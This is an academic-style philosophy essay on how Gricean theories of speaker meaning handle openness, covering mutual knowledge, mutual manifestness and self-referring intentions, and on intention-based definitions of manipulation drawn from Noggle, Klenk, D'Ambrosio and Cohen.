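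Neale reports the philosopher John Searle's observation that people sometimes speak up from a sense of duty without caring whether anyone believes them. They plainly mean what they say, so Neale requires only that the speaker intend the audience to entertain the thought. Even this weaker requirement excludes a police officer who recites a caution because the rules require it and doesn't care whether the prisoner understands it. On any definition that includes I2, the officer means nothing by the caution. Recanati leaves room for another answer, since he allows that an utterance might communicate by making an intention apparent even if the speaker doesn't have that intention. But this makes meaning depend partly on what the speaker appears to intend, whereas Grice defined it by what the speaker actually intends.

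Indifference also matters in Strawson's case of the arranged evidence. Grice's clause excludes the arranger if he wants the watcher to stay mistaken. But if he foresees the mistake and doesn't care whether it happens, he doesn't intend the watcher to think anything false, so the clause doesn't exclude him, which Strawson would not have accepted.

One could strengthen the clause with a phrase from Bennett, whose condition mentions what the speaker "intends or expects" the audience to think. That would exclude the indifferent arranger, but also honest people. A doctor might tell a suspicious patient that a lump is harmless, wanting him to take her word for it but expecting him to think that she is relying on her soothing manner. She would still mean that the lump is harmless. So it seems better to keep Grice's wording and accept that it excludes planned misunderstandings but not all foreseen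 ones.

### Explaining meaning by an absence

Schiffer objected to the whole approach. Recanati quotes his view that no condition requiring the speaker "not to have certain intentions" will deal adequately with the counterexamples. Recanati answers that Schiffer's own counterexample was directed at Grice's specific clause, which depends on R1, and doesn't work against a definition without R1.

The three positive intentions describe what the driver is doing when she flashes her headlights, and the clause forbidding hidden reliance only excludes cases in which something else keeps that from counting as meaning. This also answers the objection that it seems odd to explain meaning by the absence of deception, since a list of the tricks she isn't playing doesn't tell us what she is doing. Many ordinary concepts include a negative condition like this. A gift is something one person hands to another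 without requiring payment, but not charging is only part of what makes it a gift.

A more serious worry is that the clause looks ad hoc. If deception prevents someone from meaning something, the positive intentions should explain why, but they can't, because the schemers have them too. Grice's ideal offers only a sketchy explanation. The clause identifies which cases count as meaning something more convincingly than it explains why they do.

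Even the boundary is open to dispute. In *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, Pavese and Radulescu argue that a person can mean something while wanting his real intentions to go unrecognised. They imagine a society in which citizens and priests speak different languages and neither group may learn the other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language steals their gold and gets lost in the dark on his way to an underground passage. Someone approaches, and he can't tell whether it is a priest or a citizen. He utters a string of sounds that means "Where is the access to the library?" in one language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in the other. Both buildings are near the entrance to the passage, so either answer will help him find it.

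Pavese and Radulescu hold that if the stranger is a priest, the thief has asked him where the library is. But the thief didn't specifically intend to ask about the library, and he doesn't want the priest to recognise the intention he did have. They compare the thief to a player in a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Bratman, who fires at two targets at once and wins only if she hits exactly one. If she hits the left-hand target, she has hit it intentionally, although she never specifically intended to hit that one.

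The example is more damaging to I2 than to the prohibitive clause. The thief wants the priest to rely on the premise that a stranger is asking about the library, and to think that the stranger wants him to rely on it. The thief hides his willingness to be understood in the other language, but that is not a premise in the priest's reasoning, so Grice's clause doesn't exclude the thief. A general ban on hiding any communicative intention might. A follower of Grice could say that the thief has a conditional intention, to ask about the library if his listener is a priest. Pavese and Radulescu reply that the priest attributes an unconditional intention to the thief, and so doesn't strictly recognise the one he has. This is perhaps not a problem for Version B, which requires only that the audience think the speaker has the intention, and Pavese and Radulescu acknowledge that Grice wavered between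 "think" and "recognise".

Grice wrote the clause to exclude certain cases from a definition of meaning, but the kind of influence it describes looks very much like manipulation. The host gets his visitor to act on one consideration while making the visitor think he was supposed to act on another. A definition of manipulation could instead require this pattern, with some adjustment to cover the man with the handkerchief, who doesn't want the detective to think about his intentions at all.

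## Mutual knowledge and self-referring intentions as ways to stop the regress

An endless list of conditions is not a problem if one fact satisfies all of them, just as a woman's height makes her taller than endlessly many smaller heights. Schiffer looked for such a fact in the situation that a speaker and an audience share. Other philosophers looked for it in the speaker's intention, which they allowed to refer to itself.

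Schiffer's proposal in *Meaning* (1972) relies on mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the proposal, a speaker must intend to bring about a state of affairs that makes it mutually known that she is trying to produce a response in her audience by getting them to recognise that she is trying to produce it.

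This excludes all the earlier schemers at once. The employee at the bridge table doesn't want his boss to know that he was supposed to see through the smile. Alice, who warns Bob about her own scheme through two friends, wants him to be wrong about something further up the series. Every such schemer wants the target to be mistaken at some level, so none of them intends the plan to become mutually known, and Schiffer doesn't need to add a clause for each new trick.

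### How a candle generates every level

Suppose that Nadia and Tom are sitting face to face at a table with a candle on it. Nadia knows that there is a candle, knows that Tom knows this, knows that Tom knows that she knows it, and so on. Schiffer showed that a few facts about their situation are enough to generate the whole series. Wilby (2010), in *The simplicity of mutual knowledge*, sets out his definition. Two people, S and A, mutually know that p if and only if there are properties F and G such that:

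1. S is F.
2. A is G.
3. Being F and being G are each sufficient for knowing that p, that S is F and that A is G.
4. For any proposition q, if being F and being G are each sufficient for knowing that q, then each is also sufficient for knowing that they are both sufficient for knowing that q.

If K(x, q) means that x knows that q, the last two clauses are:

∀x ( Fx ∨ Gx → K(x, p) ∧ K(x, FS) ∧ K(x, GA) )

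∀q [ ∀x ( Fx ∨ Gx → K(x, q) ) → ∀y ( Fy ∨ Gy → K(y, ∀z(Fz → K(z, q))) ∧ K(y, ∀w(Gw → K(w, q))) ) ]

In the example, p is the proposition that there is a candle on the table. F is the property of being Nadia, awake, with her eyes open and her wits about her, facing Tom across the candle. G is the corresponding property of Tom. The levels follow in order:

- **First level.** By clauses 1 to 3, Nadia and Tom both know that there is a candle.
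- **Second level.** Put p in place of q in clause 4. Nadia then knows that anyone who is G knows that there is a candle. By clause 3 she also knows that Tom is G, so she can infer that Tom knows there is a candle. Tom can infer the same about her.
- **Third level.** Anyone who is F or G can therefore know that Tom knows there is a candle. Put that in place of q in clause 4. Tom then knows that anyone who is F knows that he knows there is a candle. He also knows that Nadia is F, so he can infer that she knows that he knows.

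Each result goes back into clause 4 as a new q, and nothing stops the process.

The same reasoning applies to what people say. If Nadia tells Tom across a table that the firm is running out of money, they can both see and hear that she is telling him. She needs to intend only that one situation, although it has endless consequences.

An example from Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, shows how easily mutual knowledge can fail. Two people stand on either side of a thick pane of glass, and each wrongly believes it is a one-way mirror that only he can see through. Each watches the other looking at an animal off to one side. Each knows that the animal is there and that the other knows this too. But each thinks the other can't see him, so neither thinks the other knows that he knows. Clause 3 fails because neither realises that the other is in the same position as himself.

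### Whether anyone could know so much

Grice worried that Schiffer had replaced one regress with another. Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs, and most people would lose track of "she knows that I know that she knows" after a few repetitions.

One response is to stop the series early. Wilby quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that people work through the levels only as far as they need to or can, which is usually not very far. Wilby replies with a well-known puzzle about two generals camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, who may be captured. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but he won't attack unless he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but he won't attack unless he knows it arrived, and so on.

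No number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were enough and one fewer were not. The general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. He could do this safely only if the other general would attack whether or not it arrived. But then the last message would make no difference, and one fewer would have been enough.

The puzzle of the generals shows why it is hard to justify stopping at any particular level, which was also the problem with Grice's appeal to practical limits. But it doesn't show that ordinary conversation needs every level, because speakers are less cautious than the generals, who refuse to move without certainty. Nadia would warn Tom in a noisy bar even if she weren't sure he would hear her.

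Schiffer's own reply is that knowing something doesn't require having thought about it. In an example that Peacocke quotes, Schiffer trusts that every philosophy don in Oxford knows that his maternal grandmother was never married to Benito Mussolini. Few of them can have thought about this, but any of them would immediately infer it from what he already believes. In the same way, Nadia may know that Tom knows that she knows about the candle because she would say so if asked.

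That is convincing for the lower levels, but at the fiftieth Nadia couldn't follow the question, while the don would answer his without hesitation. To cover the whole series, "would infer" has to mean something like "would infer with unlimited memory and patience", and this is less clearly a kind of knowledge.

Wilby more plausibly identifies mutual knowledge with the finite situation itself. Nadia and Tom mutually know about the candle because of how they are placed, and the levels only follow from that. He treats the situation as a relation between two people that one can't break down into separate states of each. *Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space* supports the general direction. It objects that an analysis in levels misses how people who look at something together know directly that it is in the open.

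This objection counts against the endless list more than against the situation that generates it. Treating openness as a basic relation with no parts also has a drawback. When two people wrongly believe that they are hidden behind a one-way mirror, one can then say only that they lack openness, whereas Schiffer's clauses make it possible to say exactly what is missing.

### What people are able to work out

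Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who founded relevance theory, an approach to communication, replaced mutual knowledge with a weaker notion, mutual manifestness. According to Recanati, they call a thing manifest to a person if that person can perceive or infer it. It is mutually manifest to two people if it is manifest to both, manifest to both that it is manifest to both, and so on. They require a speaker to intend to make it mutually manifest that she wants to inform her audience of something.

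The advantage of manifestness is that nobody has to have any of the beliefs in the series. If Nadia gives her warning clearly while Tom is daydreaming, he doesn't know she is warning him, but he could easily have noticed. Something can also be manifest without being true. If you wrongly believe it is raining, it is manifest to you that the pavement is wet. People can therefore make an intention manifest without having it, though nobody could then know that they had it.

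But it is unclear how easily a person must be able to infer something for it to be manifest to him. Suppose Nadia leaves the newspaper report in the printer, and Tom could work out that she did it if he spent an afternoon thinking about who knew of the firm's debts. If that is enough, her intention is manifest to him even though he will never discover it. If only easy inferences count, the series stops after a few levels, and a theorist has to specify where it stops.

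Peacocke avoids the second difficulty in his own account of people attending to something together by requiring only that each person's surroundings contain enough information to support the further conclusions, using the kind of reasoning the person already uses. A conclusion may be available to someone even if it is too complicated for him to hold in his mind, so his mental limits don't restrict how open the situation is. However, this makes the printer case worse, because the clues to what Nadia did may all be available to Tom.

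Peacocke thinks openness requires both availability and people's awareness of it. The two people at the glass are a hard case for manifestness too. Each is visible to the other, but neither would conclude that the other can see him. Whether their attention to the animal is mutually manifest depends on whether "able to infer" means able to infer given one's mistaken beliefs.

The vagueness matters less when the question is about the speaker's intentions. Nadia is counting on Tom not to work out who left the page, however easily he could, so she doesn't intend to make her plan manifest.

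### An intention that refers to itself

The other way to get an endless series from something finite is to use a single intention that refers to itself. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested in the 1970s that a speaker intends the audience to respond because they recognise this very intention. Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, built a theory of communication on a similar idea. They hold that communicative intentions are unusual in that the speaker fulfils them simply by getting the hearer to recognise them. When Nadia tells Tom about the firm, she expresses a belief and a wish that he share it. Once he recognises this, she has communicated, whether or not he believes her.

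It looks as if Tom must already recognise her intention in order to recognise it. Bach and Harnish answer that he starts with the general presumption that anyone who speaks to him has some intention he can identify. He then uses her words and the circumstances to work out which one. If someone tells him "I'm going to pay you back for that", he can be sure the speaker means something before he has decided whether it is a promise or a threat.

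Bach and Harnish define the kind of intention they have in mind as one that is "intended to be recognized as intended to be recognized". Taken literally, that reaches only I3. To go further, the intention has to refer to itself, as it does in a definition that Recanati considers. Let J be the intention that the audience respond in a certain way and that they recognise J. The series follows from J:

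1. The first part of J is the intention to produce a response, which is I1.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise J. They can't recognise the whole of J without recognising its first part, so she intends them to recognise I1. That is I2.
3. J therefore involves I2, and the audience can't fully recognise J without recognising I2. So she intends them to recognise I2, which is I3.
4. The same step leads from I3 to I4, and so on without end.

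Peacocke uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show why the self-reference matters. One of its entries reads, "Rome is Italy's capital and this encyclopedia contains this conjunction." If the encyclopedia is committed to whatever its entries imply, it is committed to this entry, to being committed to it, and so on. If the entry instead stated only that Rome is Italy's capital and that the encyclopedia contains the information that Rome is Italy's capital, the series would end, because the entry would no longer refer to itself. Having I1 and I2 without J is like having only this second entry.

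People don't intend every consequence of their intentions. A woman who intends to drive to work doesn't intend to wear down her tyres, even if she knows that she will. So the derivation doesn't prove that anyone with J has I50. But it does show that someone with J would be working against herself if she also tried to hide I50, or any other intention in the series. That is enough to rule out the schemers, since each of them is trying to hide one of these intentions.

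### The infinitely long formula

Sperber and Wilson objected that no one could have an intention like J. They noted that we can often replace a reference to a thought with the thought itself. For example, if Peter believes what Mary said, and Mary said that it is raining, then Peter believes that it is raining. They claimed that the audience must make such replacements to grasp a communicator's intention fully. But if you replace "J" in the definition of J with that definition, you get another "J", which you must replace in turn. The result is an infinitely long formula, which no mind can hold.

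Recanati replies that people often grasp a thought without spelling it out. You can understand that Peter believes what Mary said even if you have no idea what she said. Recanati also uses the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of a lover who wants his beloved to know everything about him. "Everything" includes this wish, because if she didn't know about it, she might suspect him of concealing something. A complete list of what he wants her to know would never end, but his wish is easy to understand.

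You can't understand some sentences without knowing which thought they refer to. If someone says "This belief of Paul's is really crazy", you have to know which belief she means. But Recanati points out that this is a fact about understanding sentences. On his view, a thought can be about another thought in two ways. It can contain the other thought, as when you think that Mary said that it is raining, or it can pick the other thought out by a description, as when you think of whatever Mary said. Only a thought of the first kind would have to be infinitely long to refer to itself.

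Blackburn's lover has a suitable description, because "everything about me" covers his wish without mentioning it, though Recanati doubts that speakers have one. Blackburn proposed that a speaker has a bunch of intentions, one of which is that the audience recognise all of them. But he didn't say how to tell which intentions belong to the bunch without referring to the bunch again. Recanati thinks the phrase "this very intention" doesn't help, because something must first settle which intention it picks out. He concludes that the problem is serious and may have no solution.

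Peacocke's work suggests one. Suppose a lazy man's friend urges him to start thinking about an urgent problem, and he thinks, "This thinking is coming too late." His thought refers to itself, and it may well be true. Peacocke distinguishes this from a thought meant to refer to its own content, which arguably fails to refer to anything. The lazy man refers to something happening in his mind without needing to describe its content. Nadia could perhaps pick out her intention in the same way, just as she could pick out a headache without describing it.

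If that is right, J is possible, but it doesn't follow that ordinary speakers have it. The driver who flashes her headlights is thinking about your lights, and perhaps about whether you will understand her, but she is unlikely to be thinking about her own intention as well.

### Recanati's own definition

Recanati objects that one argument for J being unavoidable assumes what it sets out to prove. According to this argument, the speaker's intention to communicate is presumably what makes a remark an act of communication. But to communicate is to make that intention manifest to someone, so the speaker must intend to make this very intention manifest. Recanati replies that the intention to communicate may be different from the intention that the speaker makes manifest by communicating. Similarly, someone who hangs a painting in her hall intends people to see the painting, but her intention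 to hang it isn't part of the painting.

His own definition therefore omits J. It relies instead on his ban on conflicting intentions and on the strengthened I2, the intention that the audience recognise the speaker's basic intention as open. The basic intention is now to give the audience reason to believe that certain conditions hold, whereas for Grice it was to produce a belief. These are the conditions that hold in a typical case of the act the speaker is performing. In a typical assertion, for example, the speaker knows what she asserts and wants the audience to know it too.

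Recanati made this change because people can assert things that they don't expect or even want anyone to believe. A press officer may go on denying a story after she and the reporters mutually know that it is true. She can still intend to give them a reason to believe her denial, because Recanati counts something as a reason even if other information defeats it. Hearing that a friend keeps a bird gives you this weak kind of reason to think that she has a pet that can fly, even if you know that the bird is an ostrich.

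As a result, the speaker achieves her basic aim as soon as the audience recognises it. When the reporters see that the press officer is giving them a reason to believe the denial, they have that reason, even if they give it little weight. Recanati, like Bach and Harnish, distinguishes communicating with people from persuading them. Openness is a feature of communicating, and the definition may leave out what the speaker hopes to achieve by it.

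### Common knowledge as part of meaning

Warner (2025) returns to Schiffer's idea in *Gricean Theories of Reference*. He keeps Grice's 1957 conditions but adds that the utterance must ensure common knowledge of the speaker's intention. "Common knowledge" is his term for mutual knowledge, which he treats as an ability. Under ideal conditions, the people involved could work through any number of levels, but in practice they can manage far fewer because their memory and time are limited.

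Warner also gives a reason for wanting openness that doesn't depend on counterexamples. Victor and Victoria would each like to go to the opera if the other goes, but would rather stay at home than go alone. Their phones die before they can decide. If they have agreed to go whenever this happens, it is common knowledge that both will go, and neither has to wonder what the other is thinking. Speakers and hearers are often in a similar position. For example, if Alice is running out of petrol and her passenger Stan knows where to find some, it helps them both if what he means is completely out in the open. This only partly answers the complaint that conditions against deception look ad hoc, because Warner accepts that people can coordinate without common knowledge.

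His account of how common knowledge arises is simpler than Schiffer's. A process generates common knowledge in a group if it leads everyone to know something and ensures that everyone knows it has this effect. In his example, an aeroplane pulled a banner advertising anonymous HIV tests over a baseball stadium in Cleveland in 1996. Everyone who looked up learned about the tests and could see that everyone else who looked up would learn about them too.

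But as stated, these two conditions guarantee only two levels of knowledge. Suppose a manager emails Nadia and Tom separately with the same news, each with a private note saying that the other has been told. Both know the news, and both know that both know it. But Nadia doesn't know that Tom's email had a note about her, so she doesn't know that he knows that she knows. The banner creates further levels because the people in the stadium could all see that they were in the same position. Schiffer's fourth clause covers this, since it applies to every proposition that people can know from the situation.

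Warner's definition also differs from Schiffer's in that it depends on what the utterance actually ensures, rather than on what the speaker intends to make mutually known. In one of Warner's examples, Stan tells Alice that Bob's Hardware is nearby, meaning that she can get petrol there. Alice has never heard of the place and thinks he wants to go shopping. Stan's intention doesn't become common knowledge, so on Warner's definition he didn't mean that there was petrol nearby. Most people would say that he did mean it and that Alice misunderstood him, so the definition seems to fit successful communication better than speaker meaning. Warner quotes a 2020 definition by Neale and Schiffer that avoids this result because it requires only that the speaker intend the matter to be common ground.

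### Meaning something without wanting recognition

The thief in the monastery is a problem for all these proposals. He utters one string of sounds that is a different question in each of two languages. If Pavese and Radulescu are right, he asks the priest a question, but he doesn't want his real intention to become mutually known, because that would reveal that he speaks both languages.

Pavese and Radulescu object to the view that the thief asks both questions with a variant in which the same sounds are an order to bring only champagne in one language and an order to bring only water in the other. By the same reasoning, someone who used them without minding which drink arrived would have given two contradictory orders. It would be odd to say instead that the thief asks nothing, since the priest understands a question, answers it correctly and gives the thief what he wanted.

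The thief has something to hide, so a defender of mutual knowledge might be content to call his question defective. Another variant is harder to dismiss. A speaker says "Can you pass the salt?" without knowing whether the other person will take it as a question or an order, and is happy with either. She conceals nothing and wouldn't mind if he realised that either would do. But there is no particular intention, to ask or to order, that she wants him to recognise. One could reply that she openly means something less definite that covers both. That is plausible for the salt, but less so for the thief, because a library and a chapel are different places.

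Pavese and Radulescu think the most promising way forward for Grice's followers is to allow more complicated intentions, such as the thief's conditional one. That would be difficult for J, because the point of J is that the audience should recognise the speaker's actual intention, and the priest attributes a different one. Mutual knowledge has the same difficulty because nobody can know something false. Mutual manifestness handles this better, since an intention can be manifest to someone even if the speaker doesn't have it.

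### What counts as a failure of openness

Although the proposals agree about the smile at the bridge table, they disagree about people who aren't scheming.

| Proposal | What counts as a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schiffer's mutual knowledge | The speaker doesn't intend her intention to become mutually known | A host switches on the porch light and doesn't care whether his guests realise why |
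| Warner's common knowledge | The utterance doesn't make her intention common knowledge | A passing train drowns out Nadia's warning |
| Mutual manifestness | The speaker doesn't intend her intention to be mutually manifest | The same host |
| Self-referring intention | The speaker doesn't intend the audience to recognise this very intention | The thief, even though the priest answers his question |
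| Recanati's ban | The speaker has an intention that conflicts with some member of the series | Alice, when she sends Bob messages through two friends |
| Grice's prohibitive clause | The speaker wants the audience to rely on something while thinking she intends otherwise | The host who throws the five-pound note |

The host with the porch light hides nothing, but he fails three of these tests because he lacks an intention they require. That may be the right result if the question is whether he meant anything by switching on the light, but it would be wrong if the question were whether he was being underhand. Nadia is in the same position when the train drowns her out. Only the two bans limit failures of openness to cases of hiding something, though they give different results for the five-pound note.

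No proposal in the table excludes an ordinary lie. Bach and Harnish asked why a definition should exclude such intricate deceptions but allow the simplest kind. They argued that Schiffer's final version couldn't allow for lies, because it requires the reason the speaker offers the hearer to be mutually known, and a liar knows that his reason is a bad one. But a liar can easily satisfy the simpler version with which this discussion began. If a recruiter lies to Tom that the firm is in excellent health, he wants it to be mutually known that he is trying to get Tom to believe this. He conceals that he doesn't believe it himself and that he intends to mislead Tom, but none of these definitions requires a speaker to reveal an intention to mislead.

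## Definitions of manipulation that rest on the manipulator's intentions

Unlike a definition of speaker meaning, a definition of manipulation can't leave out a liar's intention to mislead. Philosophers disagree about what a manipulator has to intend, and some think carelessness is enough.

### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looked for a feature shared by very different cases. A swindler poses as a police officer to get a woman's savings. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn the stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

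Satan and the sulker don't deceive anyone, so deception can't be what the cases share. Noggle proposed that manipulators try to move a person's "psychological levers" away from their ideal settings. He named three levers, each with its own ideals:

- Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to the true beliefs that are relevant to it and to no others.
- Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Satan tries to make Christ want bread more than he wants to keep his fast, although Christ thinks the fast matters more.
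- Emotions should suit the facts, and should make things stand out only as much as their relevance warrants.

Sulking influences people through their emotions. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She already knows that Hansel would prefer Chinese food. He sulks so that she will, out of sympathy, give his preference more weight than he thinks it should have.

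Reasonable people disagree about which facts are relevant and how much anger an insult deserves, so Noggle had to decide whose standards count, and he chose the manipulator's. On his definition, A acts manipulatively towards B if and only if A tries to move B's beliefs, desires or emotions further from what A takes to be the ideal settings for B. Lying works the same way, since someone who asserts what he thinks is false has lied even if the claim happens to be true. Noggle also thought it made little sense to forbid manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it.

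On this definition, no method is manipulative in itself. A campaigner who describes starving children in vivid detail is engaged in moral persuasion if she thinks their suffering deserves the sadness she arouses, but in manipulation if she thinks that sadness is excessive.

A drawback of this approach is that it rules out manipulation by sincere people. According to Noggle, a racist who stirs up fears that he shares is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. The same is true of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, and of a child who sulks because she really thinks her wishes matter more than everyone else's. The conclusion about the child is the hardest to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, which Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, acknowledges that people call young children manipulative even when they seem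 too young for complicated intentions.

Noggle saw no need to require that manipulators hide their intentions, because a person may know that someone is tempting him. His definition still covers many hidden intentions, since hiding an intention often involves planting a false belief about it. When Nadia leaves the newspaper report in the printer, she moves Tom's beliefs about the firm closer to the truth. But she also wants him to believe, falsely, that he found the page by luck, and only this makes her act manipulative on Noggle's definition.

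### Pressure and good arguments

Pressure is harder to fit into these definitions. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook called Mark who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark doesn't seem to be giving her a false belief, and if he means the threat, her alarm is appropriate.

Noggle's latest theory, the Mistake Account, is partly an answer to such cases. He defends it in his book *Manipulation* (2025) and summarises it in the encyclopedia entry. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. A trickster gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Someone who applies manipulative pressure gets the target to act akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. For example, a father who thinks it best to refuse his daughter a new phone may buy it just to stop her nagging. Noggle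 had explained temptation in roughly the same way in 1996. In the entry he leaves open whether his claim about pressure will convince people.

Cohen (2025) is not convinced. In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, he uses a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and only one of them wants to. That parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen regards this as manipulation, even though the reluctant parent hasn't made a mistake or acted against his better judgement.

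In another of Cohen's examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity, but he wouldn't have stopped in the street. He gives now, partly because he wants to set an example. The beggar has chosen his moment very skilfully, but the father acts on his own values.

A defender of Noggle could say that the beggar wants embarrassment to count for more than it should. That might be true of some beggars, but the same reply is less plausible for the parent who calls to the children, since their disappointment is a reason to go.

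Another difficulty is that people may manipulate others with good arguments. In a case by Moti Gorin that Cohen quotes, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques accepts them after careful thought and takes his own life. Gorin argues that James manipulated Jacques without interfering with his reasoning.

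Noggle could reply in two ways. If James thinks that life is worth living without God, he is counting on Jacques to act on a belief that James considers false. James presumably also wants Jacques to think that James is arguing out of interest in the truth. Either would make James a manipulator on the 1996 definition. But if he is a manipulator for the second reason, it is because of his hidden purpose, and it may be simpler to define manipulation by hidden purpose.

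### Covertly strategic speech

D'Ambrosio defines manipulative speech by the speaker's intentions. In the version of his theory published in *The Monist* in January 2026, he defines it as "a deliberate, coordinated violation of the two core Gricean norms of conversation", which he calls Cooperativity and Publicity. Grice thought that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute to its shared purpose. A manipulative speaker violates Cooperativity by pursuing her own goals at the expense of the audience's. She violates Publicity because she intends her speech to appear cooperative and takes steps to ensure that it does. D'Ambrosio's slogan for this combination is "covertly strategic speech".

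The definition requires both violations, so strategic behaviour does not count as manipulation if it is not also covert. A barrister who cross-examines a hostile witness, for example, pursues her client's interests at the witness's expense, but everyone in court knows she is doing so.

One of Cohen's examples shows how the definition can be useful. An employee has to report a costly blunder to her manager. She wants him to be angry with a colleague, and she knows he will suspect that colleague immediately. So she describes the blunder first and waits a few sentences before saying who was really responsible. By then the manager is furious with the colleague, and learning the truth doesn't entirely calm him down.

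The employee has said nothing false and left nothing out. The manager wants to know who was at fault so he can respond sensibly, but she has arranged the report to defeat that aim, which violates Cooperativity. She also presents it as an ordinary report so he won't wonder about the order, which violates Publicity. There is no reason for a definition of speaker meaning to exclude her, because she openly means every sentence and hides only her purpose in ordering them that way.

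Manipulators who mean well are a problem for D'Ambrosio's theory, which requires manipulation to be at the audience's expense. Cohen describes Michael, whose friend Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does. Michael thinks they should both take a master's degree until the job market improves. He gives her this excellent advice in an unenthusiastic voice so that she won't guess he plans to follow it himself. Cohen thinks Michael is being manipulative, but he is helping Rachel get what she wants. D'Ambrosio could drop the requirement about the audience's expense, but the theory would then apply to many tactful remarks. The theory is also limited to speech, so it doesn't cover Nadia's page or the handkerchief near the scene of the murder.

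D'Ambrosio's *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) describes a technique he calls pied piping, in which the speaker postpones deciding what she meant. She says something that allows several interpretations and waits to see how the audience responds. She can then commit to whichever interpretation suits her and plausibly deny the others. Suppose a manager tells a junior accountant, "It would be a pity if the auditors saw this before Friday." If the accountant hides the file, the manager can treat the remark as an instruction. If he objects, she can say she only meant that the figures weren't finished.

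When the speaker settles on an interpretation, she tries to retroactively change the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted together. D'Ambrosio adds elements of game theory to the usual model of common ground because neither side can be certain how it will change.

Like the thief who spoke to the priest, the manager may have no particular message that she intends the accountant to recognise, so she is a difficult case for a definition based on a hidden message. It is easier to say that she hides a plan, because she doesn't want the accountant to realise that she is waiting to see what he does.

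### Manipulation in plain sight

Radim Bělohrad argues that a manipulator must hide something. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives the most direct reply, with several counterexamples. In one, a mother objects to something her daughter has decided, though the matter is trivial and none of the mother's business. She reminds her daughter how hard it was to bring her up and asks how she can treat her own mother this way. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but it works anyway. In another, Dan is feeling lazy and tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him but that John could surely solve it in no time. John knows that he is susceptible to flattery, but he solves it.

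These two cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because people sometimes fail to hide what they want to hide. Dan may have hoped John would take the compliment as sincere. John saw through him, but this doesn't show that Dan was being open.

Bělohrad makes a similar point. He accepts that manipulation can work on someone who sees through it, but asks whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about what he is doing. This is close to Strawson's idea that people who warn or inform could declare their intentions without defeating their purpose. Cohen replies that describing how one could make someone feel guilty is different from doing it, so the description predictably has no effect. That is true, but the better test is whether the manipulator could do both at once. The mother probably couldn't make her daughter feel guilty by complaining about her hardships if she added that she was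 exaggerating them for that purpose.

The parent who wants to go camping could say, "I'm asking the children now because you'll find it hard to refuse them," and then ask them. The other parent would find it just as hard to refuse. This is the best evidence that manipulation doesn't require a hidden intention. Cohen also mentions open-label placebos, which seem to help patients even when doctors tell them that the pills are placebos. These are doubtful examples of manipulation, because few people would say that a doctor had manipulated a patient who knew this and agreed to take the pills.

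Bělohrad could still say that open pressure is coercion. Cohen answers with the example of sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The companies often choose attractive people, and the doctors know why the representatives are charming. The charm still increases sales, but it would be absurd to say that the representatives coerce the doctors. Cohen also imagines a husband who pretends he wants to go out because his wife will then try to seduce him into staying at home. She realises this and carries on. If open seduction were coercion, each would be coercing the other in a game both had chosen to play.

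So influence need not be hidden for people to call it manipulation. Someone could reserve the word for hidden influence and call the rest pressure, but would then have to explain why people readily use one word for both.

### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk thinks that manipulation, whether open or hidden, is negligent. On his view, manipulators choose a way of influencing someone because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. A method reveals reasons if it helps the person recognise the reasons she has and respond to them. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion.

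Klenk states this as two conditions that a manipulator violates. Let C(m) mean that the influencer chooses method m, and R(m) that m reveals reasons to the target. The arrow □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so":

- Negligence I: ¬R(m) □→ ¬C(m). If the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- Negligence II: C(m) □→ R(m). If the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons.

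A person who violates either condition manipulates. Suppose a doctor and a salesman both show a patient the same accurate chart of a drug's benefits. If the chart had been misleading, the doctor would have thrown it away, but the salesman would have kept using it as long as it sold the drug. The salesman violates Negligence I even though the chart is accurate.

Klenk added the second condition because of an imaginary case in which you can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. A proof always reveals reasons to Mr Spock, so Negligence I doesn't imply that you are manipulating him, even if your purpose is nefarious. But it is hard to see how Negligence II helps, because any proof you chose would reveal reasons too.

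The account handles cases of pressure well, because the parent who calls to the children and the cook who threatens to hurt himself both choose whatever will get results. It also counts as manipulative a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. Klenk uses her as a counterexample to Noggle, since voters who accept good arguments are not making a mistake. Noggle could reply that she probably wants them to believe, mistakenly, that she shares their concern.

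Unlike Noggle, Klenk thinks people can manipulate others without intending to lead them astray. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron similarly argues that a manipulator may simply want to get her way and be reckless about how she does it.

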